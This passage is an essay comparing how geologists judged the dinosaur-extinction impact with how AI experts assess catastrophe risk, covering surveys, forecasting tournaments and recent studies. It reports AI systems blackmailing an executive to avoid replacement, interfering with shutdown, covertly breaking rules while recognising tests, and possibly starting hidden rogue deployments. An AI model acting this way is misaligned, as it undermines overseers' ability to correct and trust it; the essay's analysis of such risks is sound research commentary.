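The extinction claim needs a separate calculation. The argon dates allow the impact and the extinction to be up to 32,000 years apart in either direction. If the two were unrelated and the impact could have happened at any time in 100 million years, the chance of so close a match would be:

64,000 / 100,000,000 ≈ 0.06 per cent

That suggests a likelihood ratio of more than 1,500 in favour of the extinction claim. But this ratio leaves out the Deccan eruptions, which also overlapped with the extinction. If the impact was the cause, this overlap was a coincidence too, and its chance was about 0.7 per cent (700,000 years of eruptions in 100 million years).

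The impact and volcanic explanations each require one coincidence. The coincidence that impact requires is about eleven times as likely as the one that volcanism requires (0.7 / 0.064 ≈ 11), so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is about 11, not 1,500.

Volcanoes also start with an advantage. Earth magazine lists two other great extinctions, at the ends of the Permian and Triassic periods, that scientists attribute to floods of lava, and none besides the K–Pg that they link to an impact. Suppose that this record makes eruptions ten times as likely as an impact to cause a mass extinction (an assumed figure, and perhaps a generous one, since most lava floods of the past 200 million years did not raise extinction rates). The odds are then about even:

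1/10 × 11 ≈ 1.1 to 1

The match in dates therefore could not settle the cause by itself. The rock layers give much finer timing. In New Mexico, flowering-plant pollen declined within about 140 years of the iridium spike. Gaps in the sediment could make that figure too precise, so this calculation uses a margin of 5,000 years either way. If the eruptions caused the extinction, it could have happened at any point in their 700,000 years, and the chance of it falling that close to the impact would be 10,000 / 700,000, or 1 in 70. With the same assumed prior, the odds become 7 to 1 for the impact. With the full precision of 140 years, they would be 250 to 1. Neither ratio should be multiplied by the earlier 11, because both measure the same coincidence more finely.

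These odds apply to the plants and plankton whose fossils are common enough to show such timing. For other species, Forber and Griffith work out what a gap below the boundary is worth. Let a be the chance of finding a fossil at a given level if the species was alive then, and q the chance that a species that died out separately was still alive. If a search of that level finds nothing, the likelihood ratio in favour of a separate extinction is:

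(1 − qa) / (1 − a)

If q is 0.5, the ratio is 1.06 for a dinosaur with a 10 per cent chance of being found, so an empty level is very weak evidence. For a plankton species with a 99 per cent chance, the ratio is about 50. The gap above the last dinosaur bone was therefore a poor objection to the extinction claim, though a similar gap for common plankton would have been a very good one.

Forber and Griffith also warn against circular reasoning. Supporters sometimes used the impact to date the extinction of species with poor fossil records, then cited their sudden extinction as evidence that the impact killed them. The calculation also cannot distinguish an impact acting alone from one that struck species already weakened by eruptions, since either would have left deaths at the impact layer.

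### The companion star, Bedout and Manicouagan

Other impact claims offer a test of this explanation. If geologists had simply come to favor catastrophic explanations after 1980, they should also have accepted impact claims with weaker evidence.

In 1984 the paleontologists David Raup and Jack Sepkoski reported that extinctions had peaked about every 26 million years. One proposed cause, which Cleland describes, was a small, faint companion to the Sun that regularly sent comets towards the planets. Its supporters named it Nemesis. By Kepler's third law, a star with that period would have an average distance from the Sun of:

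26,000,000^(2/3) ≈ 88,000 times the distance from Earth to the Sun, or about 1.4 light years

That is much closer than any known star, but infrared surveys of the whole sky have not found it. The evidence for the cycle was also weak, because much of the fossil data could date an extinction only to within about five million years, a fifth of the supposed interval. Kyte and Wasson's Pacific sediments, which run from about 67 to 33 million years ago, should contain an iridium spike from another comet shower around 40 million years ago, but they show no clear one. Icy comets might have left little iridium, but that possibility is not evidence for a shower.

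Other scientists could not confirm the physical traces reported for the proposed Permian impact. In 2001 Luann Becker, Robert Poreda and their colleagues reported finding gases from space in rocks from the end of the Permian, 252 million years ago. The gases were trapped in buckyballs, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. The team inferred an impactor 6 to 12 kilometres wide, about the size of the Chicxulub asteroid. According to Earth magazine, Kenneth Farley and Sujoy Mukhopadhyay re-examined sediments from the Chinese site that Becker's team had studied and found no helium from an impact. Becker answered that they had sampled the wrong layers and that their method diluted the result.

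Three years later Becker's team proposed a crater, the Bedout High, under the sea north-west of Australia. Critics disputed the geophysics, the chemistry and the date. Becker complained that they offered no plausible alternative explanation, but they could doubt the measurements without one. Cleland includes similar gases in buckyballs among the later evidence for the K–Pg impact, where they mattered little because iridium and quartz were already convincing evidence. Much of the case for an impact at the end of the Permian depended on these gases.

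Manicouagan, in Quebec, is an undisputed impact crater, originally perhaps 85 to 100 kilometres wide. It formed about 215 million years ago, some 14 million years before the end-Triassic extinction, and no other mass extinction matches its date. Geologists therefore reject a link between the impact and a mass extinction. Many paleontologists took the same view of the K–Pg impact in the 1980s, but their dating evidence was much weaker.

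Manicouagan also shows that a large impact need not cause a mass extinction. By the rule of twenty, its 100-kilometre crater implies an object about 5 kilometres across. That object would have had about a sixth of the volume of a 9-kilometre asteroid, so Manicouagan is only weak evidence about what the Chicxulub impact could do.

### The Younger Dryas

The longest-running of these disputes concerns the Younger Dryas, a cold period of some 1,200 years that began about 12,900 years ago. In 2007 Richard Firestone, James Kennett and their colleagues, including Becker and Poreda, proposed that one or more objects from space had exploded over North America. They argued that the explosions set off fires and the cooling, killed the mammoths and reduced the human population. The team reported iridium, tiny diamonds, spherules and soot, but no crater.

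Several other researchers reported at a Geological Society of America meeting in 2009 that they could not reproduce the high iridium values. Kennett told Earth magazine that his team was facing what Alvarez had faced. The hostility may have been similar, but other researchers had confirmed the Berkeley team's iridium finding. Smit and Hertogen found iridium at Caravaca in the same year that the Berkeley team announced it, and laboratories with no stake in the theory soon found more.

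Dating is another weakness. The archaeologist David Meltzer found that only three of 29 sites in the debate dated to the start of the cold period, according to Archaeology's *What Caused the Deep Freeze of the Younger Dryas?* (2014). Vance Holliday and colleagues also objected, in *Comprehensive refutation of the Younger Dryas Impact Hypothesis (YDIH)* (2023), that supporters have never settled on one consistent account of what happened.

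Sweatman (2024), in *Rebuttal of Holliday et al.’s Comprehensive Gish Gallop*, answers that the critics brought no new evidence, and that researchers had found markers at more than 50 sites on five continents. This count is weaker evidence than the spread of iridium at the K–Pg boundary, because it includes any site with "some combination" of tiny diamonds, spherules and platinum, and finding one marker at a site does not confirm a different marker elsewhere. Supporters replied again in February 2026 with *Holliday et al. (2023): Systematic Misrepresentations of Younger Dryas Impact Evidence*, which accuses the critics of distorting the published work.

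In the same month *PLOS One* retracted two of the supporters' papers. One had reported shocked quartz, the kind of evidence that had mattered most at the K–Pg boundary. The editors explained in *Retraction* (2026) that the team had not sampled the whole section, so nobody could tell whether similar peaks occurred at other depths. The radiocarbon dates also ranged from centuries before the cooling to centuries after it. The Berkeley team had faced the same question about its iridium and answered it by analysing ten million years of rock at Gubbio.

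The other paper reported comet dust in sea-floor cores from Baffin Bay. According to its retraction notice, *Retraction* (2026), experts identified some of the supposed impact fragments as foraminifera, and the recommended calibration method moved the dates outside the Younger Dryas. Christopher Moore, the corresponding author of both papers, told Retraction Watch (*Controversial comet theory struck by two new retractions*) that the main issue was "procedural" and that he would have preferred corrections. A retraction does not show that a paper's conclusion is false, but here the faults affected the dates and the identification of the particles, and the argument depended on both.

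Supporters have kept looking for evidence in Greenland. Kennett, Mayewski and colleagues (2026), in *Platinum-group elements, shocked quartz, and nanodiamonds in a Greenland ice-margin sequence*, report many possible impact materials in ice from the start of the cooling. They concede that no single material is proof and rely on finding them together. This resembles consilience, but the materials all come from one stretch of ice, so interpreting them depends on the same assumptions about its age and condition. The platinum-group metals also peak in the sample above the supposed impact layer, which the team attributes to slow fallout. If a peak counts as support whether it is in the layer or above it, looking for one is not a very demanding test.

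Volcanoes are a rival explanation for the Younger Dryas cooling too. Nana Yobo, Brandon and colleagues (2026), in *Volcanic forcing of global climate cooling at the Younger Dryas onset*, measured osmium isotopes in sediments from a Florida sinkhole. The ratio of osmium-187 to osmium-188 dropped from about 0.72 to 0.51 at the start of the cooling. Either a meteorite or material from the mantle could cause such a drop, so they also examined the mix of metals, which resembled that of volcanic gas. They cite other work that puts a platinum peak in Greenland ice, often used as evidence for an impact, about 50 years before the cooling began.

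The volcanic explanation is also uncertain, though that does not strengthen the evidence for an impact. The largest drop in the Florida ratio, to 0.39, came about nine centimetres below the level that marks the start of the cooling. *A possible volcanic origin for the Greenland ice core Pt anomaly* ranks two eruptions from around that time 16th and 17th out of 1,113 by the sulphur they released. If the fifteen larger eruptions did not set off similar cold periods, other conditions must have contributed to this one, perhaps ice sheets and ocean currents that were already unstable.

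### How far did geologists move?

Some of the strongest opponents of these newer claims are impact specialists, who can't be objecting to impacts in principle. Christian Koeberl, who studies impact craters, co-chaired the Geological Society of America session *Myths and Misrepresentations surrounding Cosmic Impact claims* (2026). Philippe Claeys, who had helped identify the type of asteroid that struck at Chicxulub, spoke there. The title of his talk stated that platinum-group elements do not support a Younger Dryas impact.

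In the early 1990s Raup proposed that impacts had caused all five great extinctions. Bevan French of the Smithsonian Institution told Earth magazine that an impact had become some researchers' first choice of explanation for any sudden and puzzling event. But no impact has been widely accepted as the cause of any great extinction except the end-Cretaceous one.

A geologist might start with odds of 1 to 100 for an impact at the Younger Dryas, the same as for one at the K–Pg boundary, and assume that each of six markers is three times as probable with an impact as without one. If the markers were independent, together they would multiply the odds by 3⁶, or 729, raising them to about 7 to 1. If one mistake in dating or sampling could produce all six, they might multiply the odds by little more than 3, to about 3 to 100. A geologist can therefore apply the same standard to both impacts, accepting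 the K–Pg one and doubting the Younger Dryas one.

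## What evidence do AI experts have about catastrophe, and has it moved them?

The AI catastrophe claim is that advanced AI could cause deaths on a vast scale, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Geologists could test the impact claim against rocks, but an AI catastrophe has not happened, so experts have to judge the claim from theory, forecasts and the behaviour of existing AI systems.

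The most debated version of the claim has four links: AI becomes far more capable than people, it pursues aims that its makers did not intend, people fail to stop it, and the result is catastrophic. If each probability assumes that the earlier links have held, the probability of the whole chain is their product:

P(catastrophe) = P(far more capable) × P(unintended aims) × P(people fail to stop it) × P(catastrophic result)

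People could also cause a catastrophe by misusing AI. That would not require the second link, so this product leaves out part of the risk.

### The alarmed view and the sceptical view

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California make the case for alarm in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They start with training, which adjusts billions of numbers until a modern AI system's outputs score well. Nobody writes the rules the system follows, and nobody can read its aims from those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those aims to match only loosely what the training rewarded. Their example is evolution, which gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar provides energy, yet humans went on to invent sweeteners that provide none.

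A system far more intelligent than people would have reason to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off, since both help with almost any aim. It could kill everyone without hating anyone, by using up what people need to live. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how it would win, but they think people would lose, just as a chess player can be sure of losing to a computer without foreseeing its moves. They also think developers would get only one attempt, because developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, and nobody could correct a failure in a system strong enough to do so.

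The philosopher William MacAskill replied that evolution is a poor comparison because developers can watch an AI in many situations, including some designed to provoke bad behaviour, and then retrain it. He also thinks the argument about a single attempt depends on a sudden leap in capability. If AI improves more gradually, developers can test their methods on each generation before the next. The second objection matters more because it concerns whether people could learn from their mistakes in time.

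Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because companies must turn new abilities into useful products and organisations must then change how they work, which is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which depends on what people let it control. People can limit that power with audits, monitoring, restricted access and ordinary computer security. They argue that an AI that badly misread its instructions would fail at minor jobs first, so nobody would trust it with important ones. They call catastrophe from unintended aims a speculative risk, meaning nobody knows whether its probability is above zero.

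Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, answered in July 2025 that doctors and lawyers had already taken up AI quickly, even though mistakes in their work can do serious harm. They added that an AI doing research inside an AI company does not have to wait for the rest of the economy. This is a good reply to the first link, but it mostly does not address the argument about limiting AI's power. Supporters of the alarmed view doubt that companies will hold back. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes AI companies as stuck in a collective action problem, in which even a worried developer keeps going because its rivals would.

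In November 2025, members of the two camps published a joint statement in *Asterisk* magazine. They agreed that nobody had yet solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims its makers intend. They also agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the October 2023 survey. AI Impacts invited researchers who had recently published at six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them, or 15 per cent, took part. One group of participants estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of their 1,321 answers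 was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority of very high estimates pulled up the mean.

A second group of 661 estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI. The first question already covers that outcome, so the second group's estimates should have been no higher. But 51 per cent of the second group put the chance at 10 per cent or more, compared with 47 per cent of the first. That gap is small, but other inconsistencies are larger. Participants gave machines a 50 per cent chance of being able to outperform people at every task by 2047, but of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues accept that such effects of wording are a reason to doubt the accuracy of the forecasts.

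Between 2022 and 2023, surveyed AI researchers came to expect machines to outperform people sooner, but they did not come to think catastrophe more likely. The date by which they expected machines to outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, fell from 14 to 9 per cent, and the median was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. However, the surveys did not follow the same people, and the 2022 sample was much smaller. Support for giving AI safety research a higher priority did grow, from 49 per cent in 2016 to 70 per cent in 2023.

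Some researchers object to the survey questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in the survey because of its framing, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. In the summer of 2024 they asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Three per cent named existential risk and 4 per cent alignment and control, while 11 per cent named malicious use and 9 per cent misinformation. In the same survey, 87 per cent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

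These results conflict less than they seem to. A researcher who puts extinction at 5 per cent may still worry most about misinformation, because it is already happening. Few researchers in the 2024 survey ranked existential risk first, but that doesn't reveal how likely they think it is. The survey also had lower participation. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4 per cent.

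Other groups have given very different answers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three risks they most feared would cause harm between 2025 and 2030. No more than 27 per cent chose any one risk, and weapons and cyberattacks came first. But someone who feared a catastrophe later in the century could still have chosen other risks for such a short period. Before a public event at Harvard on AI and existential risk, attendees gave an average answer of 50.5 per cent to nearly the same question that AI Impacts had asked.

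### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 in which participants had to defend their forecasts to people who disagreed, which surveys rarely require. The 169 participants included experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The median AI expert gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3 per cent chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13 and 0.38 per cent. Neither group persuaded the other much.

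By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's short-term questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts and the superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on the first link, but it is weaker evidence about their judgement on the other three.

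*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project the institute ran in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers. For eight weeks the two sides read background material, debated online and met in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

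The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited something like an argument about the risk itself, namely a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose.

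Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Both sides also thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in almost all economically relevant fields by 2100, with sceptics giving this a 90 per cent chance and concerned participants 88 per cent. They disagreed instead about when AI would go far beyond that level, how often it would develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond.

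Moderate disagreements of this kind multiply. Suppose that both sides give the first link 90 per cent, but one gives each of the other three 65 per cent and the other gives each of them 10 per cent:

0.9 × 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 25 per cent

0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.09 per cent

These inputs are invented, but they give results close to the two starting medians. Proof of the second link alone would raise the sceptic's estimate to only 0.9 per cent.

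### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for events by 2030 that would change their forecasts. The table gives the median chance each side assigned to an event, and the median risk of existential catastrophe it would assign if the event happened.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
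| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| A panel chosen by the concerned side accepts a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
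| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |

Theory hardly moved the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. A solution to alignment would cut the concerned group's estimate to 2 per cent but leave the sceptics' unchanged, because they had never thought the problem likely to kill anyone. Both groups would respond strongly if people like themselves changed their minds, the concerned group if alignment researchers became less worried and the sceptics if superforecasters became more worried.

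Some of these answers were unstable. The concerned group's median risk was 37 per cent in a ten-minute version of the question about deadly events, and 17 per cent after longer thought. Such events could show that AI is dangerous, but they could also prompt governments to act.

An accepted solution to alignment would have brought the sides much closer together, but each side gave it only a 5 per cent chance. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much the participants could expect to gain from one of the best questions, whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points on average, given how likely each answer was. The events up to 2030 that the participants examined explained little of their disagreement.

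### Evidence for each link since 2025

The evidence is strongest for the first link. METR, the evaluation group the forecasters had in mind for the first event in the table, measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete by how long they take human experts. In March 2025 it reported that the length at which AI succeeds half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On METR's stricter standard of 80 per cent success, the best result was 1.5 hours in April 2026, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert had forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year.

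AI that does well on test tasks does not always make people more productive. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and were allowed to use AI on a random selection of them. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use it, although they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. This supported Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between an ability and its usefulness. But the trial used tools from early 2025, and AI has improved so much since then that the 19 per cent figure is now mainly of historical interest.

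For the second link, researchers have put AI systems in situations where their instructions conflict with something else. In June 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies as email assistants at invented firms. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 had access to messages showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and it tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave few other options, and had seen nothing similar in real use.

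To check whether Claude was just playing along with a contrived story, Anthropic had it state whether it thought the situation was real. Claude blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it judged the situation real and in 6.5 per cent of those where it judged it a test, the opposite of what one would expect if it were play-acting. The experiment therefore shows that such behaviour is possible, though not how common it would be outside a scenario built to produce it.

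The evidence favoured the sceptics more in a dispute over whether AI models resist shutdown. Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and warned it partway through that the computer would shut down if it continued. In 79 of 100 runs, o3 interfered with the shutdown program so that it could finish. When Palisade instructed it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 runs. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared when they stated clearly that shutdown took priority over the problems. Much of the apparent self-preservation was probably confusion about which instruction to follow. Palisade later reported that clearer instructions reduced the resistance in its own tests but did not end it in every model.

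The results on the third link, whether people can stop a misbehaving AI, are mixed. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety group, trained o3 to reason about a rule against secretly breaking its instructions. Covert violations fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent of test runs, the kind of large improvement that sceptics expect from ordinary engineering. But the trained model also wrote more often that it was probably being tested. The researchers found that this accounted for part of the drop, and good behaviour in tests is less reassuring if a model can recognise them.

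METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) has since examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Starting such a group is easier than acquiring resources and evading shutdown in the outside world, so this is not yet the first event in the forecasters' table, but it is a step towards it. The median sceptic in 2023 gave that event only a 1 per cent chance of happening by 2030.

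For the fourth link, no experiment is possible. In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied whether AI could drive humanity extinct through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. Its researchers thought even an all-out nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, pointed out that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would do so too:

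8 billion × 0.0001 = 800,000 survivors

To cause human extinction, an AI would have to intend it, control important physical systems, deceive people for a long time and keep itself running without human help. The team considered this extremely difficult but could not rule it out. This finding supports the sceptics on extinction, but it is weaker evidence against the wider catastrophe claim, because a disease that left 800,000 survivors would still have killed almost everyone.

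### Have the experts moved?

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Many of the same people answer each time, so the surveys can show how individuals' views change, which the AI Impacts surveys could not. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters twice predicted how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants changed their prediction by no more than one point.

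That scale measures importance, and a technology can be important without being dangerous. In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the experts' median estimate was 2 per cent by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. By 2030, the corresponding estimates were 0.08 and 1 per cent. The experts also gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause a much smaller disaster, one that killed at least 50 people or did at least 100 billion dollars of damage. The superforecasters put this chance at 70 per cent, so their doubts about extinction do not come from thinking AI is harmless.

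Even the figure for rapid progress is below the 12 per cent that AI experts gave for the same kind of catastrophe in 2022. The two groups had different members, so this doesn't prove that experts have become less worried. But there is no sign that four years of faster progress than expected have made the typical expert more worried. The panel's results also need careful reading, because the Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report after a critic found an error in how it had presented one question, according to a note on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

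*Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several individuals who give far higher numbers. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50 per cent, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70 per cent within three years if governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown. Each estimate is from a single moment, so they don't show whether any of the three has changed his mind.

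Two of the most famous AI researchers have changed their minds. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. He had thought that AI more intelligent than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. He changed his mind partly because copies of a digital system can share what each has learned, and human brains cannot. His reasons mainly concerned the first link.

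Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, also became alarmed in 2023 and put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20 per cent. In January 2026 he told *Fortune* that his optimism had since risen "by a big margin". He credited his work on what he calls Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without aims of its own. If it works, it would break the chain at the second link. Companies would still have to adopt the design, though, and he did not say that the systems they were already building had become safer.

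## Which lessons carry over to AI, and which do not?

Several writers have compared AI with an asteroid, mostly to argue about whether people should prepare for it. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) imagines that astronomers have found a large asteroid heading for Earth, like the one that killed the dinosaurs, and that half of them see at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. He thinks people would rush to deflect it. He writes that half of AI researchers gave AI similar odds in a 2022 survey, yet the main responses were "denial, mockery, and resignation". His figure is on the high side, since the median answer to that survey's general question was 5 per cent. A bigger weakness is that astronomers could see the asteroid and track it until they agreed on whether it would hit, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether the dangerous system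 will ever exist.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Stuart Russell used an asteroid analogy to answer people who thought superhuman AI was too far off to worry about. He argued that if an asteroid were due to hit in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody can say in advance how long a solution will take. This is a good reply to that excuse, but it too starts with an asteroid that someone has already found.

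Narayanan and Kapoor draw the opposite conclusion in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI has no comparable past events and no tested theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard any probability of an AI catastrophe as a guess. They are right about the frequency of impacts, but estimates of how deadly an impact would be are less certain. Since 1980, the leading explanation for the darkness at the K–Pg boundary has shifted from dust to sulphur and partly back to dust.

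Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, nevertheless looked for a base rate by grouping AI with other alleged threats to human survival, including asteroids, supernovae and biological weapons. The average chance of extinction was about 0.005 per cent using one kind of mean and 0.0004 per cent using another. Several of these threats are natural hazards that life has survived for hundreds of millions of years, so they are a doubtful guide to the risk from a new technology.

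In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the scientist Michael Nielsen comes closest to comparing how experts form their opinions, though his example is climate science. He recalls that Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about human-caused warming because they trusted different simple models. Scientists agreed only after decades of better models and observations. Nielsen thinks the AI debate is still at the "toy model stage", and that experts disagree largely because they need different amounts of evidence to be convinced.

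None of these writers uses the history of how geologists changed their minds about the K–Pg extinction. The lessons below are inferences from that history, and they have not been tested the way the geological claims were.

### Splitting the claim and naming the evidence

Geologists could agree that an asteroid had hit the Earth long before they agreed that it caused the extinction, because the two claims depended on different evidence. AI experts can likewise judge each part of the catastrophe claim separately. Someone can accept that AI will become far more capable than people and still doubt that it will pursue unintended aims, and evidence for the first should not count as evidence for the second.

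The danger is that people then multiply the links as if they were unrelated. Suppose that a forecaster is sure of the first link and gives each of the other three a 50 per cent chance. If the three are independent, the probability of catastrophe is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 per cent

But one fact, such as how suddenly AI becomes more capable, might decide all three. If they are either all true or all false, the probability is 50 per cent.

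Shocked quartz was stronger evidence than iridium because volcanic rock did not contain quartz with crossing planes. AI researchers could look for similar evidence by agreeing before an experiment on a result that only one side expects. For example, they disagree about why some models interfere with their own shutdown. One explanation is that the model is protecting a lasting aim, and the other is that it is confused about which instruction comes first. Both predict interference when instructions conflict, so more demonstrations of that kind do little to show which is right.

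A better test would give the model clear orders in several unrelated tasks. The two sides would agree beforehand that the telling result is a model that keeps pursuing the same forbidden outcome in all of them, even at the expense of the work it was given. Suppose they also agree that this has a 60 per cent chance of happening if the model has a lasting aim and a 3 per cent chance if it does not. The likelihood ratios for seeing the result and for not seeing it are:

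0.60 / 0.03 = 20

0.40 / 0.97 ≈ 0.41

A sceptic who started at 10 per cent would move to about 69 per cent after a positive result and about 4 per cent after a negative one. Both sides would have committed to those changes before anyone knew the result.

The strongest objection is that the impact and volcanic hypotheses predicted different things about rocks that already existed, while the two sides of the AI dispute may predict the same behaviour from today's models. People who fear hidden aims expect a sufficiently capable system to behave well until it no longer needs to, and sceptics expect good behaviour too. Good behaviour would then be about equally likely under either view, so observing it repeatedly would do little to settle the dispute. The proposed test avoids this problem only if it finds something, and even then the result may not apply to the tested model's successors.

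### Independent results and blind tests

Geologists had iridium results from separate laboratories, and then shocked quartz, which did not depend on iridium. AI researchers often repeat one another's experiments, but several groups that give similar prompts to the same few models share most of their assumptions. Tests of behaviour, studies of a model's internal calculations and records of real use would be more independent of each other. Anyone could collect rock from the cliffs at Caravaca, but the last two kinds of AI evidence are harder to get because companies decide who may examine the inside of their best models or see how customers use them.

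Blind tests are easier to copy. In an AI version of the Gubbio test, a referee acceptable to both sides could train a hidden aim into eight of 16 copies of a model, then give all 16 to several teams without saying which were which. Some teams would study only what the models wrote, and others would study their internal workings. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight copies out of 16, so a team that guessed would almost never find the right eight.

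Such a test would bear on the third link, whether people can stop a misbehaving AI, because they first have to notice the misbehaviour. If the teams failed, a clean record in safety tests would be poor evidence that a model was safe. If they succeeded, sceptics who rely on monitoring would have better grounds for doing so. The two sides would need to agree on what counts as a hidden aim before they began. At El Kef, the specialists did not agree on the names of the species, and both camps said the result supported them.

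However, an aim that researchers plant on purpose may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Rock powder also cannot react to a test, whereas AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* says that some models can adjust their behaviour to their context, which makes safety testing harder. The referee would have to hide the test from the models as well as from the analysts.

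### Whose data, and which prior?

Geologists' views on the extinction tended to follow the fossils they studied. One would expect the same in AI, where people who study how companies adopt new technology see delays and disappointments, while safety researchers regularly provoke models into behaving badly. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* adds that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Nielsen sees an opposite bias, because people inside AI companies tend to hold beliefs that suit the market.

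Anyone can use this kind of argument to dismiss any expert, so it is more useful to ask what the expert's data could have shown. Dinosaur bones were too rare to reveal a sudden extinction. Similarly, hospitals' slow adoption of AI is good evidence about hospitals, but they would adopt it about as slowly whether or not an AI company was about to make a sudden advance in its own research.

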